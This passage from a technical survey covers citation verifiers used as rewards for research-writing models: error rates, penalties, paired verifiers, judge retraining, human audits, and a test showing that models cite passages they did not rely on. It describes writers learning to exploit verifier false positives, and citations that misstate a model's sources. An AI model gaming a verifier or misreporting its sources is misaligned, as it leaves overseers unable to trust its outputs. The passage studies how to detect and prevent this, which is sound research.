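Gupta and Joshi note that researchers disagree about whether to choose a verifier with few false positives or one with a large *J*. The evidence on random and patterned errors suggests that a verifier with a larger *J* should train the writer faster if the writer can't predict which unsupported claims will pass. If it can, a low false-positive rate matters more, because the loss then depends on the claims the writer learns to make.

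A judge's instructions can raise *f* even when the judge follows them perfectly. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a reward for research agents, lets its judge give the top rating, "fully supported", when most of a statement's information is supported. The judge could therefore accept statements that most two-way benchmarks label unsupported. Formatting makes up another 40% of the citation reward.

### Penalties and the option to say nothing

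A penalty for rejected claims works better if the writer can receive a reward of zero by leaving a claim out or saying that it found no evidence. If an accepted claim earns 1 and a rejected claim loses *c*, the writer then gains on average from including a claim only if its chance of acceptance exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*).

The verifier in the first confusion table has *s* = 0.896 and *f* = 0.37. With a penalty of *c* = 1, a claim has a positive expected reward if its chance of acceptance is above 50%, so it needs to be only about 25% likely to be supported. To make the writer hold back claims less than 80% likely to be supported, the penalty would have to be about 3.8. A claim that is certainly supported would then earn about 0.50 on average, compared with 0.896 with no penalty.

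A model can avoid a penalty for unsupported claims by making fewer claims, so the penalty needs a separate reward for covering the question. In the 2025 TREC track, the submission with the best-supported citations covered only 16% of the subtopics.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a system that trains agents to write peer reviews, uses a different limit. To prevent "evidence inflation", it penalizes an agent that makes more than 3.5 citations per source. This limits the volume of citations regardless of the verifier's error rates, but it applies equally to supported and unsupported citations, and an agent could stay under the limit by retrieving more sources.

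### Adding or updating verifiers

Requiring two verifiers to accept each claim greatly reduces false positives if their errors are independent. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2 for each, the pair accepts 81% of supported claims and 4% of unsupported ones, so *J* rises from 0.70 to 0.77. But large models tend to make the same mistakes. If the second verifier accepts 80% of the unsupported claims that the first accepts, and 95% of the supported ones, the pair's *f* is 0.16 and its *J* is still about 0.70.

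Gupta and Joshi cite a panel of nine leading models that provided only about as much information as two independent judges. They found no test of combined judges inside reinforcement learning. For citations, a program that checks whether the names and numbers in a claim appear in the source might complement a model judge better than a second model would, because it would make different mistakes.

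Another approach is to retrain the verifier as the writer changes. The survey describes a study by Li, Wu and Liu in which retraining a judge on inputs known to fool it cut false positives during training from an average of 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

*Video-FLAIR* (2026), a system that answers questions about videos, retrains its verifier during the run on up to 2,000 pairs of the current writer's outputs at a time. It decides which output in a pair is better mainly by whether the final answer is correct. A report writer has no answer key, so people or another verifier would have to judge which citation is better.

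Cai and colleagues' corrections are hard to apply here for a similar reason. Their more stable version needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second model. Gupta and Joshi report that this version has not been tested against false positives that a writer can exploit, and that it failed on wrong answer keys that matched the model's own errors.

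### Fresh human audits

People can check the current writer's claims at intervals during training. In the example where the pass rate rose from 76% to 84%, about 5% of accepted claims were unsupported before the rise and 14% after. A reader who checked 200 accepted claims each time would find about 11 unsupported ones and then about 29, which is a clear warning. With 50 claims, the counts would be about 3 and 7, a difference that could easily be chance. Yue and colleagues cite a cost of about a dollar per claim, so each check of 200 claims would cost around $200.

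The auditors also need to read some rejected claims, since they can't tell how *s* and *f* have changed from accepted claims alone. They should judge each claim before seeing the verdict, which can sway them. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the writer's own outputs at the start and the end of training.

Audits are more useful for deciding when to stop training than for correcting the reward along the way. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse took the perfect verifier at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the pattern that the faulty verifier rewarded. Few teams could afford to have people grade half of a training run.

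### Support doesn't show where a claim came from

Even a verifier that never made a mistake would leave one thing out. A cited passage can support a claim that the writer took from another passage or from memory. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for this as follows:

1. A model answered a question from five passages and ended each sentence with one citation.
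2. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence and added them to a passage that the sentence had not cited.
3. They ran the same question again and checked whether the matching sentence now cited the altered passage.

In one case, a seven-billion-parameter model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the original article was still there.

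The citation moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of sentences on three Wikipedia-based datasets and for 2.9% on a set of web passages. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, with rewards mainly for correct answers, did no better, and one was three points worse on the web passages. The test would probably have missed an improvement of less than about seven points. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may just have been following the instruction to use the passages, since the altered passage does contain the planted words.

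A reward for support should discourage some of these citations, since a cartoon summary with four extra words doesn't support the claim about Ledger. It can't discourage a writer from answering from memory and then citing a page that happens to agree. This matters little to a reader who only wants to confirm the claim, but more to someone who wants to know what the writer relied on.

Khan and Bhuyan propose running the same test during training and penalizing the writer whenever a citation follows the planted words. The test needs no judge model, but they haven't yet trained a writer with it. It would also miss a writer that answers from memory and keeps citing the same suitable page, because its citation wouldn't move.
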